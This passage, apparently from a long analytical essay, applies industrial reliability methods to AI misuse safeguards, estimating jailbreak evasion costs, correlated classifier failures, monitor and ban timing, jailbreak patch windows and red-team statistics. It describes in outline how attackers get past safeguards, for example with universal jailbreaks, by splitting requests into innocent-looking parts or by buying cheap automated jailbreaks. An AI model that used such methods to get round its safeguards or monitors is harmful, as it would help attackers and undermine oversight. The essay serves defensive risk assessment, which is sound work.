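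If safeguards double the time needed, someone who spends 12 weeks gets as far as they would have in six without them. There are then 0.30 successes a year, an uplift of 0.21. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the chatbot with safeguards would add about 210 expected deaths a year.

Uplift here is a difference, but some risk models use a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of success with AI by the chance without it. By that measure, the unguarded chatbot helps the four-week attackers most, making them ten times as likely to succeed, compared with five times for the 40-week attackers. But the 40-week attackers account for more of the extra successes (0.16 a year against 0.09), even though there are only a fifth as many of them. The difference is therefore better for setting a limit on harm.

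Suppose the developer's tolerable risk allows an uplift of at most 0.05 successes a year. The next table shows how much the safeguards would have to slow attackers down.

| Safeguards multiply the time needed by | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguards) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The required multiplier is between four and five, or about 4.3.

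For much stronger safeguards, the equations can give a negative uplift, which makes little sense because nobody has to use the chatbot. With a multiplier of eight, they give 0.07 successes a year and an uplift of −0.02. Someone who invests 12 weeks would have a 0.375% chance of success with the guarded chatbot, but 0.5% without it. The guarded curve should never fall below the no-chatbot curve, so the developer should use whichever is higher at each point. The published equations don't include this correction.

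With the correction, a multiplier of eight gives a small uplift of 0.0025. It comes from the four-week attackers, who still gain slightly from the chatbot. Without the correction, incorrect negative values for the other attackers would hide this gain.

Real attackers could do worse than the no-chatbot curve if they wasted weeks on failed jailbreaks, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. They could also do better than both curves by using the chatbot for innocent-looking parts of the work and other sources for the rest.

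### Evasion cost as a required level

The developer can convert a multiplier of 4.3, which a red team can't measure directly, into hours per request. Each week of progress must require 3.3 extra weeks of evading the safeguards. If a novice makes ten harmful requests in a 40-hour week, that comes to about 13 extra hours per request. The safeguards meet the requirement if red-teamers at least as capable as real attackers need that long to get each answer.

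The required multiplier doesn't change in proportion to the number of attempts, as a required PFD does. In the worked case, increasing attempts from 20 to 200 a year raises the required multiplier only from 4.3 to 6.7, because safeguards can't reduce the risk below what it would be without the chatbot. Even perfect safeguards would reduce successes only from 0.62 to 0.09 a year, a factor of about seven, which is too little even for SIL 1.

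The success curves matter much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. They thought that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the unguarded chatbot in the worked case only doubled each attacker's chance of success, the required multiplier would fall from 4.3 to about 1.25. A developer who mistook success in the laboratory for success in the whole attack would therefore set the safeguard requirement far too high.

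Using a single multiplier also means assuming that every request takes about the same effort to get through. A universal jailbreak takes time to find, but after that most requests take almost no extra effort. If finding one takes four weeks, the four-week attackers gain nothing from the chatbot, while the 40-week attackers still have 36 weeks of almost unrestricted use. The uplift is 0.30, even though four weeks of evasion doubled the time in the earlier example. The uplift would fall to 0.05 only if the jailbreak took almost 26 weeks to find.

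The average multiplier can also mislead. If half of the attackers in every group already know a jailbreak and the safeguards slow the other half by a factor of 7.5, the average multiplier is 4.25, which looks almost good enough, but the uplift is 0.27, more than five times the target. Clymer and colleagues keep the spread between red-team members in E(r) in their calculation, so a developer who follows them should not replace that spread with an average.

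Most published jailbreak tests are of little use for estimating E(r). *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual success rate treats an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole query budget. Its alternative gives less credit to attacks that take more steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes reporting the computation an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, as cryptographers do for codes. This is closer to an evasion cost, but the developer would still have to convert computation into the attacker's time. *Risk Under Pressure* also warns that the total computation needed for attacks can rise while some categories of harm remain disproportionately easy to reach, which is a good reason to draw a separate curve for each route to harm.

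### A fixed number of attempts

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They admit that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The most doubtful assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.

Righetti assumes instead that a chatbot able to coach novices in the laboratory would double the rate at which capable people without a biology doctorate try to make a virus. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) likewise allow for AI increasing both the number of cyberattacks and their chance of success. These increases are assumed rather than measured, but they seem more plausible than no change.

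In the worked case, suppose the guarded chatbot raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30 a year. With the multiplier of 4.3, the uplift is 30 × 0.7% − 20 × 0.45% = 0.12, more than twice the limit. The developer would need a multiplier of 7.5 to bring the uplift back to 0.05. If attempts rose to 40 a year, no safeguard could meet the limit, because the 20 extra people would succeed 0.09 times a year by other means even if the chatbot were useless to attackers.

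The formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the chatbot, so a developer who enters the higher number to be conservative can still underestimate the uplift. With 40 attempts in both places, the formula gives an uplift of 0.10, while the true figure is 0.19. The developer would have to enter a number well above 40 or use separate numbers for the two situations.

Attempts can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that media coverage of an attack may inspire copycats. A wave that tripled the attempts in both situations would triple the uplift. The limit would then hold on average but be exceeded in the years with the most attempts.

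The assumption can also err in the other direction. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems that anyone can download, allows that safeguards may deter some opportunistic misuse even though skilled users can remove them. In the uplift model, the people deterred would still make an attempt and spend all their planned time on it, because the model doesn't include attackers who decide in advance that the project isn't worth starting.

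### Time as the only cost

Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This leaves out the possibility that AI makes a successful attack more harmful. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps discover new viruses, and the average death toll of an epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from about 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each successful attack does more harm. A developer that kept D fixed would miss that increase, even if it had measured evasion time accurately.

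Safeguards do more than take up attackers' time. Someone whom the developer reports to the police may go to prison, which the uplift model would count as a delay at most. Counting only time is cautious in this case because it understates the safeguards' effect. It is less cautious when attackers can spend money instead of time, for example by buying a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in the test by giving red-team members a budget and access to the same markets, but the curve still shows only hours.

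Jailbreaks can be cheap to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in July 2026 for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. With their automated toolkit, finding one cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These costs don't include the expertise behind the toolkit, so a novice would probably have to spend more. Even so, $58 is about 0.2% of the $30,000 that a novice in the uplift model might have.

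Such differences between chatbots also complicate the no-chatbot curve. If an attacker can switch to a poorly guarded competitor, p_none should include the help available there. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown et al., 2025) uses a baseline of this kind, defining uplift as the advantage that a strong guarded model gives over a weak unguarded one. A higher baseline reduces a developer's own uplift and its required multiplier, although the public is no safer. If every developer counted the others' chatbots as part of the baseline, each could report a small uplift while the total risk from AI was large.

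### Which requests attackers make

For the shifted curve, Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded chatbot, and only take longer. Real attackers can skip a question that the chatbot refuses, split it into innocent-looking parts or look up the answer elsewhere. The red team may do some of this too, since its members can reword requests and start with the easiest. But they work from a fixed set of requests, while an attacker can find a route that the set doesn't cover.

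The other assumption is that attackers need a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number, Q, at an upper bound to be conservative. But in the shifting equation, a higher Q makes the estimate less conservative, because the attacker must then get more requests past the safeguards for each week of progress.

In the worked case, ten requests a week at 13 hours each gave the required multiplier of 4.3. If attackers need only five requests a week, the multiplier is 2.6 and the uplift is 0.14, nearly three times the limit. So a cautious developer should use a low Q in the shifting equation. An upper bound is still cautious in another part of the method, where the developer updates the safeguards after the red team has had as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

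The assumption that attempts are independent fails when attackers share a jailbreak. Sharing makes the yearly total less predictable, but it doesn't change the average as long as the success curves already account for it. They often won't, because a red team that works before release can't use a jailbreak that somebody publishes afterwards.

### Harms that need few requests

The remaining assumption is that novices can cause large-scale harm only if they spend at least two weeks on it. If that is wrong, the developer's estimate leaves out most of the people who might try. Suppose 1,000 people a year each spend one week with the unguarded chatbot. If the chance of success rises in a straight line with time spent, as in the worked case, each has a 0.25% chance. That gives 2.5 expected successes a year, four times as many as from the 20 longer attempts. Leaving out the shorter attempts is safe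 only if the true chance of success stays near zero for the first two weeks.

Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests. For example, at 13 hours per request, an attacker who needs three answers spends 39 hours on evasion, about one working week. This would hardly affect somebody who had planned to spend 12 weeks on the attack. The safeguards would have to add 120 hours of work per request to take up nine weeks of that person's time.

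Such attacks may also end before the developer can react. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond to a new jailbreak, but a response that takes a month helps only if the attack lasts longer. They leave faster attacks as an open problem.

They also see a difficulty when many routes lead to the same kind of harm, since no set of requests can cover them all. They suggest testing tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. For malicious software, the developer would choose a task such that people who couldn't get help with it probably couldn't get help with the others either, and would need evidence or expert judgement to support that choice. Scams are even harder to fit into the method, because a fraudster may need only one well-written message and there is no long project for the safeguards to slow down.

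### How far to trust the result

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is usually better than no model. They warn against relying too much on a result that changes with small details of the model. Choosing every input cautiously would make understating the risk less likely, but it could produce false alarms that burden developers needlessly. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI calls the method one possible path and expects developers to adapt it to their own circumstances.

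Others have estimated similar inputs. Righetti estimates that if AI could coach novices through laboratory work and attack planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% range for the second figure is about 1,200 to 305,000. These estimates describe AI without safeguards, so a developer could combine them with a red team's evasion curves.

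Asking experts for the final risk directly avoids the curves. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. The increase is similar to Righetti's estimate. This is weak confirmation, because Righetti used the same survey for several inputs and the two estimates cover different kinds of epidemic.

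Anterola and colleagues are more sceptical about biology. They applied the same basic structure of attempts, chance of success and harm, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. They produced figures for cyberattacks, but only as illustrations based on their own assumptions. Their conclusion applies equally to any requirement for how much effort it must take to evade safeguards against biological weapons. A red team can test the worked case's requirement of 13 hours per request, but whether meeting it keeps the uplift below 0.05 depends on success curves that nobody has measured.

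## Combining safeguards, monitoring and response

A developer whose classifier alone can't meet the required reliability level can add other safeguards. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses refusal training, identity checks, an input classifier, an output classifier, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and a daily update of its models. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of such layers, so three mediocre safeguards together could be as reliable as a single very good one. This works only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons and the slower ones still act in time.

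### When the PFDs multiply

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three safeguards share, and so always get through. Each safeguard misses about 8% of the remaining attempts, which keeps its overall PFD at 10%. All three miss a further 0.05% or so of all attempts. The combined PFD is therefore about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% found by multiplying the three PFDs together.

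Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail for one shared reason. They often describe it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, which here is 2 points out of 10, or 20%. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the combined PFD only from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas reducing the shared weakness from 2% to 0.5% of attempts would bring it below 0.6%.

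Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each misses 10% of attempts either way. A tester has to run the same attempts through all three and record how each one handles the attempts that the others missed. In the example, the second safeguard misses 27% of the attempts that got past the first, and the third misses 77% of those that got past both. Multiplying these rates gives the correct combined miss rate, 10% × 27% × 77% = 2.1%, whether or not the safeguards are independent.

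### Why AI classifiers may share weaknesses

Classifiers built from the same instructions can share the same gap. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company made the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 by sorting uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, then generating training examples from this list. If an input classifier and an output classifier are both trained from one list, neither is trained on a dangerous topic that the list omits. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so adding another classifier of the same kind would not have helped block requests about nerve agents.

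Updates can also make safeguards more alike. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds every jailbreak it learns of to the training data of both its chatbot and its classifiers. This is sensible, but the chatbot and classifiers then all lack examples of the same unreported jailbreaks.

The models underlying different classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the paper's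 preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. A company that upgraded both its classifiers to better models might therefore lower each one's PFD but gain less than it expected from having two.

However, the overlap is far from complete. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the problems that pairs of models got right. If two classifiers with a PFD of 10% were correlated to that degree, both would miss between 4.4% and 6.9% of attempts, compared with 1% if they were independent and 10% if they were identical. Adding the second classifier would then reduce successful attempts by a factor of about two instead of ten. The figures for jailbreaks could be quite different, because nobody was trying to cause the errors in these calculations.

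A test can also make two classifiers look more independent than they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote for the same problems. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw. Similarly, two classifiers that miss different requests in a test could share a flaw that an attacker can exploit to get past both. The study also found a fault that was common among weaker models but absent from the strongest, which suggests that better models stop sharing at least the simple mistakes.

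*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a more careful way to measure overlap. The method samples five answers to each question from each model and compares all 25 pairs of answers from two models. It counts the pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, then compares that count with the number expected from the other models' errors. Repeated sampling suits chatbots, whose answers to the same request can vary. The calculation is simpler for classifiers, which can be wrong about a harmful request only by letting it through.

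Buying the second classifier from another company may not make it independent of the first. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, all the leading AI companies build their safeguards with the same basic techniques. Layered systems also fail in practice, and Anthropic reports that its bug bounty and other red-teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Safeguards that work in a different way, such as identity checks or controls on laboratory materials, seem more likely to be independent, because text that deceives a language model doesn't give an attacker a false passport.

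### Adding attacks to the calculation

Chemical plants have a similar problem when hackers can reach their protective equipment. A plant's control system runs the process, and its safety system shuts it down if something goes wrong. Engineers normally give the two systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies, so ordinary faults in one don't affect the other. But *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) points out that the systems often exchange data over a network. A hacker who breaks into the control system may be able to get into the safety system from there, and could then cause an overflow and disable the protection against it. Standard LOPA would treat these as two unrelated events.

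Their method adds successful attacks to LOPA. In a simple version, T is the tolerable frequency, λ is the demand rate, and a is the chance that an attack has disabled the protective function when a demand occurs. The function can also fail for ordinary reasons, with probability p. It fails on a demand if an attack has disabled it, or if no attack has and it fails anyway:

PFD = a + (1 − a) × p

The number of harmful events, λ × PFD, must not exceed T. Solving for p gives the highest ordinary failure probability that the function may have:

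p ≤ (T/λ − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Without attacks, a is zero and the limit is the familiar T/λ. The full formula by Tantawy and colleagues reduces to this one if hackers can attack only the safety system and can't move from it to the control system.

In the earlier LOPA example, the automatic shutdown faced 0.5 demands a year and the company tolerated 0.001 explosions a year, so T/λ was 0.002. The next table adds attacks to that example.

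| Chance that an attack has disabled the shutdown (a) | Highest ordinary failure probability (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0019 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 |

In the last row, attacks alone use up the whole tolerable frequency. Even a shutdown system that never failed by itself would only just meet the limit, and if a were any higher, it would exceed it. The company would have to improve security, reduce the number of demands or add a layer that the same attack can't reach.

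An AI company can easily reach this point. Suppose it tolerates five successes in 1,000 malicious attempts a year, so T/λ is 0.5%. If 1% of the attempts use a working jailbreak, ten succeed, however well the classifier handles the other 990. Training the classifier on more ordinary harmful requests would improve p, but the ten jailbreaks would still succeed.

The case study in *Cyber LOPA* concerns a reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. Tantawy and colleagues used a test installation at Qatar University, with an industrial control system and a simulated reactor, and set the tolerable frequency at one overflow in a million years. The required risk reduction factor (1 ÷ p) depended heavily on the attacks they assumed.

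| Assumption about attacks | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| No attacks, as in standard LOPA | 113 |
| Hackers can disable the control system but never the safety system | 117 |
| Direct attack on the safety system succeeds with probability 0.3%; hackers get from the control system to the safety system with probability 4.26% | 500 |
| The same probabilities are 0.4% and 3% | 643 |

The requirement rises slightly even with a perfectly secure safety system, because hackers can still disable the control system, which leaves the safety system more to do. The last two rows show why engineers may have to repeat the calculation. In the illustration, they aim for a factor of 500 and produce a design that achieves 600. The new design is more exposed to direct attacks but less exposed through the control system, and the net effect is to raise the requirement to 643, so they have to improve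 the design again, to 650. All four requirements fall within SIL 2, so reporting only the SIL would hide a difference of more than a factor of five.

If direct attacks on this reactor succeeded with a probability of about 0.67%, no ordinary reliability would be enough, even with the route through the control system closed. The assumed figures are close to this limit, where an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the required factor by around 80%.

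Tantawy and colleagues warn that researchers disagree about how to assign such probabilities and have no agreed data for them. Their case study, which they present as an illustration, takes its probabilities from a public database of vulnerabilities and their own attempts to break into the installation. They also consider it impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders will attack over the internet. The factor of 500 is therefore not a reliable requirement for any real reactor, but comparing it with 113 shows how much a small chance of a successful attack can change the result.

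### Monitors and bans

A classifier can block an answer before the user sees it, but many monitors read the conversation afterwards. Anthropic says that its offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers, because they have fewer limits on computing power and time, but that they don't allow it to intervene right away. Such a monitor prevents harm only if:

time to detect + time to review + time to act < time until the harm occurs

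For example, a monitor might flag a conversation after six hours, a reviewer might read it two days later, and a ban might take another hour. That would be fast enough to interrupt someone whose project takes months, but too slow to stop a scammer who needs only one message.

The deadline also depends on the action. A ban stops only future answers, so it has to come before the person gets the last answer they need. A report to the police can still prevent an attack after that. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) expects that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. It acknowledges that they might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model, but provisionally leaves such cases out of its main analysis. In such a case, a ban after two days could be useless, even if the attack were still months away.

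If a monitor detects 90% of misuse and the company acts in time on 60% of those cases, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. If the company entered 10% in its layer of protection analysis (LOPA), it would be counting every detection as a timely intervention.

Bans raise a different problem because they usually depend on other safeguards. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, classifiers log suspicious requests. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and a human reviews the worst cases and may report the user to the authorities. A jailbreak that the classifiers don't detect leaves nothing in the log, so the ban fails too. Multiplying by a separate PFD for bans would count the same protection twice. Bans are more useful against someone who is still searching for a jailbreak and collecting refusals than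 against someone who gets a finished one from a friend.

Anthropic pays people between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its real-time classifiers, and runs its monitor on the systems they use. This lets it measure how often the monitor detects people who got past the classifiers, which is the figure needed for multiplying probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs). The test could overestimate the monitor's detection rate, because participants are rewarded for defeating the classifiers and may make little effort to hide from the monitor.

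### How long a jailbreak stays usable

A universal jailbreak disables a safeguard for everyone who knows it, until the developer fixes the weakness. If three appear each year and each works for ten days, the safeguard is disabled for 30 days a year, or about 8% of the time, however well it scored in testing. A classifier with a PFD of 0.1% during the rest of the year would have an average PFD of about 8.3%. To keep the disabled time to 0.1% with three jailbreaks a year, the developer would have to fix each one within about three hours.

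The 8% figure applies to someone who learns of jailbreaks immediately but tries on only one random day. If jailbreaks appear at random times, an attacker willing to wait 12 weeks has about a 54% chance of encountering at least one that works. However, ten days of access may not be enough for someone who needs months of help. The developer therefore has to know how long jailbreaks last and how long attackers' projects take.

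Most published response times are plans. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days, but a sophisticated attack that reveals a fundamental problem may require weeks or months of work on new defences. Its other report from May 2025 gives a target of days to weeks, depending on the threat. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its models every 24 hours. If there are three jailbreaks a year and they don't overlap, a one-day fix for each would leave the safeguard open 0.8% of the time, and a six-week fix about 35%.

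Those times don't include the period before the developer learns of the jailbreak. Anthropic hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and the developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks once a novice could afford them. However, The Spokesman-Review reports that some people keep new jailbreaks to themselves. Even people who want to report one may have difficulty. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers often provide no clear route to the right team, and that its writers had to contact people they knew there. Time spent finding the right person adds to the open time, however fast the engineers are.

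A fix may also be incomplete. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method in which a language model generates many variations of a few observed jailbreaks, and the developer trains a classifier on them. This greatly reduced the success of similar attacks, with a modest increase in false refusals. It also helped against less similar attacks, though Anthropic notes that the effect was smaller. Because a jailbreak may still work some of the time after a fix, the updated classifier needs a new PFD. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving edited versions of a jailbreak to different members of a red team and measuring how well the updated safeguards block them.

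### Patching or switching off

A developer that can't fix a weakness quickly can restrict access instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it can rapidly withdraw a model version worldwide or limit functions such as tool use. This should be much faster than retraining a classifier, but legitimate users lose access too. If a company switched its model off during each of the three ten-day periods, the model would be unavailable, rather than unprotected, for 8% of the year.

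Anthropic similarly had to suspend access to a model in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the US government intervened after Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and disable access. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time.

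Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more legitimate programming requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. The suspension lasted 19 days, but that doesn't show how long the fix took, because Anthropic could restore general access only after the government lifted its order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the dispute between the company and the government.

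It is also unclear how much harm the suspension prevented. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The government took the report more seriously. While the suspension was still in force, CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the severity contested.

Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. For the worst cases, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released the first version of a common framework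 for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Such ratings could help a company decide when to switch a model off and when to wait for a patch. They would be more useful in a reliability requirement if each rating came with a maximum response time, counted from the first report.

### A simulated jailbreak

How fast a response must be depends on how quickly attackers can turn a jailbreak into harm. Clymer and colleagues investigated this by simulating a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards slow their progress. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, and everyone, including people already partway through an attempt, then progresses as fast as they would with an unguarded chatbot. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how the yearly risk changed.

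If the developer does not respond, the risk rises quickly after the jailbreak and eventually levels off at a higher value. In the published example, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer responds within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so the risk stays below the threshold.

They call the month arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example numbers rather than data about real attackers. It also depends on how close the risk was to the threshold beforehand. A developer that had released its chatbot with the risk just under the threshold would have much less time.

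Like the uplift model, the simulation keeps the rate of attempts fixed. If a widely publicised jailbreak led more people to make attempts, the risk would reach the threshold sooner.

The time needed to notice the jailbreak also matters. The main argument in the safety case counts the month from when the developer identifies the risk, although a footnote seems to include the time taken to notice it in that month. If the developer took ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and another month to respond, the response would come after more than 14 weeks, too late to keep the risk below the threshold.

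The published example includes only one jailbreak. In the worked case from the uplift model, the limit was 0.05 extra successes a year, and the unguarded chatbot added 0.53. If attackers benefit in proportion to how long they can bypass the safeguards, three month-long jailbreaks a year would raise the uplift from 0.05 to about 0.17, even if the developer met its one-month deadline every time. If each jailbreak lasted ten days, the uplift would be about 0.09, still nearly twice the limit. A developer that expects jailbreaks therefore needs stronger safeguards during normal operation to compensate for the days when they don't work.

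Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response to a jailbreak before releasing a model. A rehearsal could include an unannounced jailbreak to measure detection as well as repair. The developer could then replace the arbitrary figure of one month with the time it actually took to detect and fix the jailbreak.

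## Testing whether a safeguard meets its level

One rehearsal can show a developer how quickly it fixes a jailbreak. Measuring how often its safeguards fail takes far more trials, because good safeguards rarely fail. Even a huge number of trials can give the wrong answer when people are searching for failures.

### How many tests a low PFD needs

If a safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a classifier blocks every harmful request in a test. The tester can then rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is the limit with 95% confidence:

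(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%. A PFD of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 clean tests. The weapon classifier from the first example, which may miss one request in 50,000, would need 150,000 clean tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the developer would then need about 47,000 tests to show a PFD of 0.0001.

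Good safeguards can easily fail such a test. A classifier whose PFD is exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of blocking all 30,000 requests, and one ten times better still fails about a quarter of the time. A classifier must be almost 60 times better than the requirement to have a 95% chance of passing.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent and the tester notices every failure. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 requests, each in 100 wordings that the classifier treats alike, they count as only 300 tests. If a program grades the answers and misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 6/n. Once the developer patches the classifier, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

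### Why the limit doesn't hold for attackers

The 3/n limit applies to requests drawn from the same population as the tests. Suppose the classifier always misses one form of request, which makes up a millionth of that population. A test with 30,000 random requests has a 3% chance of including it. The test would probably show a very low PFD, but an attacker who had found the form would get past the classifier every time they used it.

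A larger random sample is a poor solution. The developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding this form, while attackers don't have to search at random. If the developer found and fixed it, attackers would look for another.

The statistics become useful again if each test is a person with a fixed number of hours instead of a single request. Suppose 30 red-teamers each spend 160 hours on a chatbot and none of them succeeds. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such people would succeed in that time. To lower this limit to 1%, the developer would need 299 people to try and fail, which would take almost 48,000 hours.

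Even then, the red-teamers would have to resemble the attackers, and nobody can randomly sample future attackers. A developer can instead hire people more skilled than the attackers it has in mind, so that any error makes the safeguards look worse than they are. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, for example by raising the testers' request limits.

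A red team can disprove a claim much more easily than support one. If the requirement is that no attacker of a certain kind may succeed within 160 hours, one success by such an attacker after 30 hours shows that the safeguards don't meet it.

### Skill, access and incentives

The Frontier Model Forum lists several kinds of testers, with different weaknesses. A developer's own staff know how the system works but may miss the same flaws its designers missed. Outside firms bring expertise in fields such as biosecurity and experience with other companies' models. Bounty programmes attract many people, but the rewards determine what they look for. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks, participants have little reason to report a trick that gets a single dangerous answer.

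The size of the reward also affects what a bounty programme can show. If a company paid $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and participants spent 1,700 hours for each one they found, they would earn about $15 an hour. Experts could earn more elsewhere, so a bounty programme that finds few jailbreaks may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the best people have stopped looking. The developer should therefore report participants' hours and experience alongside the number of jailbreaks.

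Testing can also continue after release. Just as a plant runs proof tests to find hidden faults, a developer can send its classifier a fixed set of harmful requests every day. If an update accidentally raised the PFD on such requests to 10%, 29 tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Daily tests are much less likely to reveal a new jailbreak, because it isn't in the set.

### Anthropic's classifiers

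*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. A "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content, guided the creation of its training examples. The system withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming and a varied set of jailbreaks that the developers had kept out of its training. Further testing exposed weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

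The red-teamers' task was to find a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted if it satisfied at least half as many checklist items as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that got the model to answer more than five of the questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and one that got it to answer all eight was universal.

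| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found | Computing cost compared with first system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, better second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
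| The same, with a probe as first check | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The four universal jailbreaks for the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by their finders' estimates.

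One vulnerability in 198,000 queries isn't a PFD, even though the rate, 0.000005, is lower than the SIL 4 range. Most of the queries were steps in a search for a method, and once somebody has found the method, it works on at least six of the eight questions. The rate is the number of known breaks divided by a measure of effort, so it could help a developer compare how hard two systems are to defeat, but it doesn't show that either meets a required PFD.

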